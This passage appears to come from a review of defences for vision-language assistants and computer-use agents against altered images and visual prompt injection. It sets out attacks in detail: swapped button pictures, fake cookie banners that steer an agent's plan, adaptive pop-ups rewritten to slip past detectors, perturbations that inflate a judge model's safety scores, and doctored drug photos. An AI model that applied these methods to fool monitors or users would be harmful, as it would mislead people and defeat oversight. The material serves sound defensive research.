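| Inspection prompts and QuISE (*QuISE*) | Yes | No | No |
| Fine-tuned CLIP (Lu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, calibration | No |
| Retrained probes, verifiers, cleaning and smoothing (Khanmohammadi and colleagues) | Not the main measure | Yes, mostly AUROC | No |
| Training with blank and mismatched images (Ahmed and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes, but without an attacker |

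An example from the Dyslexify experiment shows a change in confidence that the accuracy scores leave out. The picture showed a gun and carried the word "banana". The original CLIP model gave "banana" a probability of 96.8%, while the defended model gave "firearm" 75.4% and "banana" 24.6%. The defence corrected the answer and left some uncertainty, which is appropriate for a picture with conflicting evidence. The accuracy score would have been the same if the defended model had given "firearm" 51% or 99%.

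The missing measurements matter more for attacks that get past a defence. QuISE leaves 25% to 32% of attack-caused errors uncorrected, and it doesn't protect users who receive those answers unless the model also hedges. Disagreement between edited copies, or a large change in the encoder's output after added noise, could signal that the model should hedge. Testing this would require counting how often the signal appears with false answers and how often it appears with correct ones.

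## Tests of safeguards around the agent

Safeguards outside the model can limit the damage from a misread screen when the agent acts on its reading or reports it. Most of these safeguards control actions, such as clicks and payments. Fewer guard against false statements, which can also cause harm, such as telling a user that Roaccutane is safe during pregnancy.

### Checking each click from outside

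*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats a misdirected click as a security problem. In its example, an attacker has compromised the agent's software, which swaps the pictures of two buttons, "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials", in the screenshot before the model receives it. A model that aims for the first button then clicks the second. The team tested the swap and the click on a working display but didn't connect a language model, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a model would be deceived.

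The guardrail intercepts every click. It crops the screenshot around the click point and compares the crop with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. Separately, it compares the agent's written reason for the click with sentences describing permitted and restricted actions, such as "save the current document to disk" and "reset all user credentials and passwords". If either the crop or the reason is closer to a restricted example than to a permitted one, the guardrail blocks the click. The check takes about 14 milliseconds.

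The largest test used 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications. For each screenshot, Liu's team simulated one correct click and three misclicks. The best version of the guardrail blocked 87.4% of the misclicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct clicks. It could still be a nuisance with an accurate agent. If an agent made 50 misclicks in 1,000 clicks, the guardrail would block about 44 of them and about 106 correct clicks.

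The two checks catch different problems. In 20 cases with identical grey buttons, such as "Send", the reason check caught all of the harmful clicks and the picture check caught none. But the harmful reasons in that test were explicit, such as sending stolen API keys, and a deceived agent would give an innocent reason. When the agent's reason was to acknowledge an alert but it clicked the admin button, only the picture check caught the click.

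Neither check would likely help with the false "Payment failed" notice on the train ticket site. The agent would click the real "Pay" button, as intended, and a failed first payment is a sensible reason to try again. The guardrail is better at catching clicks that miss their target than false beliefs about the page. The team also didn't test it against an attacker who alters a button to fool the guardrail's own image encoder.

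### Fixing the plan before the agent sees a screen

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) split the agent into a planner and a vision-language model. The planner never sees the screen and turns the user's request into a complete program. The vision-language model reads the screen, but it can only supply values the program requests, such as a button's coordinates or whether a cookie banner is visible. Text on a page therefore can't add a step. If the plan doesn't include sending an email, an advert that tells the agent to email a password has no effect.

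The planner has to prepare for screens it can't observe, so its average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of the plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

This isolation reduces how many tasks the agent completes. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks. With a fixed plan, the agent solved 31 of those on the first attempt, or 28%. It solved 62 in at least one of five attempts, which is why the paper claims that the design retains up to 57% of performance. Reaching 57% in practice would require someone to identify the successful attempt. The 28% may be slightly too low, because the unprotected agent might also fail some of the 109 tasks on another attempt.

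The paper also reports a 19% improvement for the small model UI-TARS, but this compares three attempts with a fixed plan to one attempt without one. With one attempt each, the protected agent solved 51 of 339 tasks and the unprotected agent solved 60.

A fixed plan limits which steps an agent can take, but it doesn't ensure that the information guiding those steps is true. For example, a plan for buying a train ticket might include the rule "if the payment failed, pay again". A false notice that the payment failed would then make the agent pay twice while still following the plan. Foerster's team call this kind of attack Branch Steering.

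The demonstration used a fake cookie banner inside an advert. Most plans for browsing the web include a step to dismiss cookie banners, so an attacker can predict that the agent will look for one. The agent clicked the fake banner and landed on the attacker's page.

In a second demonstration, the team had full access to UI-TARS and altered the pixels of a banner on a drug information site. The model was supposed to open a database of natural products, but it chose a link to a particular drug and gave the false explanation that the drug was categorised as a natural product. This is one example, and the team chose the explanation in advance.

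### Hiding what outsiders can write

Another approach lets the planner see the screen but covers the parts that outsiders can change. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) gives a separate model access to the hidden parts and limits its answers to set types, such as a number. In one extension, the agent can receive free text only if the user approves it. *Secure-CUA* (2026) uses handwritten rules to mask the same regions in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen that programs provide for screen readers.

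*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) argues that people who receive repeated approval requests start accepting them without checking. It also points out that limiting answers to a certain type doesn't stop false answers of that type, such as an impostor's email address.

A system called SA-CUA masks the whole screen and then uncovers only what the site's operator or the user's software controls. If the agent needs a hidden value before it can act, the system first determines the expected value from a trusted source, and fixed rules then compare the two. For example, it might look up a colleague's address in the user's contact book and compare it with the sender's address on an email. An attacker can make this comparison fail but can't use persuasion to get a false address accepted.

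Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with the fixed-plan design. The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| Test | Unprotected | Fixed plan | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: attack succeeded | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful instructions: user's task completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
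| False values: attack succeeded | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| False values: user's task completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary desktop tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary website tasks completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

The false-value test is the most relevant to deception. Its 78 tasks included emails from lookalike senders and forum posts that recommended a malicious copy of a program. SA-CUA resisted all of these attacks and completed nearly as many tasks as the unprotected agent.

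On ordinary tasks without an attacker, however, it completed only about half as many. Some tasks depend on information that no independent source can confirm, such as a seller's description of a used laptop. Masking also hides useful content. On web pages, SA-CUA hid all free text from outsiders, but it also hid 56% to 77% of the trusted items, depending on the model that wrote the masking rules.

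Strong models may need this protection less often. When tested on ten of the team's hardest attacks, Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten without SA-CUA, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two phishing emails. Ten cases are too few to show that Opus 5 needs no safeguard.

SA-CUA's rules cover the agent's actions but not its final answer, so the agent can give the user a hidden value without checking it. For example, if a user asks about the battery of a laptop in a listing, a false claim in the listing can go straight into the reply. The system already labels the value as untrusted, so it could in principle show the user that label.

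### Training an evaluator on deceptive pages

*Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) adds a trained evaluator to an ordinary agent. For every click the agent proposes, the evaluator receives the screenshot, the task and the click position. It labels the click legitimate, ineffective or deceptive and gives a confidence γ between 0 and 1. If the label is ineffective or deceptive, the agent has to try something else.

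The evaluator learns from the reward

R = γ if the label is right, and R = −α × ω × γ if it is wrong.

The weight ω is 10 for approving a deceptive click and 1 for rejecting a legitimate one. The factor α adjusts the penalty according to how ambiguous the click is. With α set to 1 and confidence at 90%, the penalty is 9 points for approving a deceptive click and 0.9 for rejecting a legitimate one.

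The formula rewards reporting confidence near 0% or 100%, although the team describes it as a way to teach calibrated confidence. Suppose a click has a 95% chance of being legitimate and a 5% chance of being deceptive. Approving it earns 0.95γ − 0.5γ = 0.45γ on average, so the evaluator does best by reporting confidence close to 100%, not 95%. If the chance of being legitimate is 90%, the average is −0.1γ, and the evaluator does best by reporting confidence close to zero. The reward trains it to be cautious about approving clicks, but the evaluator's confidence figure shouldn't be read as a probability.

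After this training, another model turns the evaluator's mistakes into short written guidance. The researchers tested the full system, DUDE, on 200 tasks from a benchmark of web screenshots. The benchmark's deceptive pages contain tricks such as urgent messages and misleading pop-ups.

| Agent | Deceived, without DUDE | Deceived, with DUDE | Succeeded, without DUDE | Succeeded, with DUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
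| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 1.5% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2.0% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 63.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 4.0% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 60.5% |

Only UI-TARS was deceived often enough to provide a strong test. The other two agents mostly clicked on areas that did nothing, so their large gains came mainly from better aim. With a smaller evaluator, UI-TARS made no deceptive clicks, but its success rate fell to 35.5%. When the team gave a closed model only the written guidance, the deception rate fell from 25.0% to 19.4%.

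The setup is partly unclear, because the paper gives a limit of three steps per task but reports averages of more than 20 steps for some agents. The pages were fixed screenshots, and nobody tried to design a page that would get past the evaluator.

### When the attacker knows the safeguard

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried this against other safeguards. Their pop-ups contain ordinary requests, such as "Your session has expired", with a button that leads to an attacker's page or downloads a file. The destination appears in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

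The agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B. For each safeguard, a language model rewrote the pop-up and tested it on the protected agent for up to ten rounds, using the safeguard's feedback but without access to its weights. The table shows how often an agent working from screenshots alone completed the harmful action, such as typing into a fake sign-in page.

| Safeguard | Original pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
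|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks whether actions fit the task | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of safe reasoning in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Success on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Several safeguards had stopped nearly all the openly malicious pop-ups from the older VPI-Bench. SnapGuard's good initial result came almost entirely from a measure of image complexity, which the attacker could change without making the pop-up any more truthful.

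The team then retrained the detector, WARD-2B, on their attack pages. It stopped every attack in their test, but it also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 77% for an agent that also read the page's elements. They do not report testing the retrained detector against an attacker who had adapted to it.

As with the payment notice, a fake session notice can look identical to a real one, so a safeguard needs information from outside the image to tell them apart, such as where the button leads.

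### Comparing the picture with the page's text

An agent can also check an image against the page's underlying text and structure. Foerster and colleagues tested this check against their own fake cookie banners. It worked when the banner was a simple image advert, because the page's structure labelled it "Advertisement". It failed with a type of advert that lets the advertiser supply code, because the attacker's code replaced that label with one for a cookie banner.

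Page data can also be incomplete. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that an accessibility tree may not show which element lies on top of another. *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that agents using both images and page data also give attackers more ways to reach them. In the earlier tests with false labels, contradictory page text misled models that had read the picture correctly. When the image and the text disagree, it is therefore better for the agent to stop than to prefer the text.

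This cross-check works better for buttons than for photographs. A button usually has a label and a destination in the page's code, but a product photograph may have only a caption, which the dishonest seller can also write.

### Asking a second model

Foerster's team also had a second model check the first model's choices. The altered banner on the drug site got past this check, although the attack wasn't designed to fool the second model directly. The output looked legitimate because the first model had chosen a real link and given a plausible reason. A checker that interprets the image correctly can still approve a bad choice if it accepts the first model's explanation.

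In other cases the same picture misleads both models. The altered photograph of Roaccutane misled five of the six assistants that Zhang and colleagues tested. Someone who got the false answer from one of those five and then asked the other assistants would have got it again from four of them, which would look like strong confirmation.

An attacker can also target the checker. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that score images for quality or safety. Its perturbations, kept within 8/255, made a model more likely to answer "Yes" to simple questions about an image's contents and moved the model's hidden states towards those of high-scoring images.

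With full access to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attack raised the average safety score of a set of unsafe images from 28 to 83 out of 100 under one scoring prompt. Images computed against that model also raised the average score from its larger relative, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from 79 to 91 on one quality measure.

The effect nearly disappeared on GPT-5, where average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.70 points. Wang and colleagues describe the transfer to commercial models as robust, but changes that small would rarely alter a decision. A closed second model therefore seems to protect against this attack. It offers less protection against altered photographs that many models misread in the same way. The verifiers in the confidence experiments also became less reliable as attackers gained more access to them.

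### Searching the web

A reverse image search starts from the altered picture, so it can return the attacker's target. A text search may be no better if the search words come from the assistant's reading of that picture. For example, an assistant that mistakes Roaccutane for a prenatal supplement may search for the supplement and find accurate pages about its safety. Its answer would then be based on genuine sources but false for the medicine in the photograph.

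If the user types the name printed on the box, the altered pixels don't affect the search. Text searches are also useful for checking claims that should leave a public record, such as the death of a famous person. They help less with a private photograph or a newly listed product.

### Protecting the reader

Click checks, fixed plans and masking all control what an agent does, but none requires checking what it tells the user. Grok's long answer about Tylenol revealed its error by naming Roaccutane. Assistants could routinely reveal such errors by naming what they saw before giving a verdict, as in "This appears to be Natalben, a prenatal supplement, which is generally safe".

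Naming the object helps only if the reader can recognise a wrong name. Someone who photographs an unfamiliar mushroom may not know that "oyster mushroom" is wrong. The safeguard therefore protects people better when the picture shows something with a readable name than when they depend on the assistant to identify it.

The trials on commercial assistants scored the models' answers, not readers' reactions, so they don't show how often people would notice that an answer doesn't match the picture. The closest evidence is the phone-app study, in which people overlooked faint text but weren't comparing an answer with a picture. A direct test would show people the same altered photograph with either a bare verdict or one that names the product, then count how many in each group reject the false advice.

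Cryptographic proof of origin does not rely on a vision encoder, so no perturbation aimed at one can get around it. A camera or publisher computes a hash, a short code that depends on the exact contents of the image file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so if a news agency had signed its photograph of the moon landing, a copy altered towards "fake news" would fail the check.

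An attacker can remove the signature, though, and a missing signature is weak evidence of tampering as long as many honest pictures have none. Resizing or compressing a picture also changes its hash, which invalidates the signature unless the software adds a new one. A dishonest seller could sign an altered product photograph, and the signature would prove only who issued the file, not that a model will read it correctly. The method is most useful for pictures from a known publisher.

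Companies can also change how they present an assistant's answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the outputs of vision-language models should not be presented as authoritative while altered images can still fool the models. People might learn to ignore a general warning under every answer, as they do with repeated approval requests. With a label tied to the specific answer, such as "identified from the photo only", the reader would know what to check.

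A stricter option is for the assistant to withhold some verdicts. It could refuse to judge a medicine's safety from a photograph and ask the user to type the name on the box. This would inconvenience many honest users, and such limits can fail. For example, two models usually decline to identify people, but both named Elon Musk in an altered news report.
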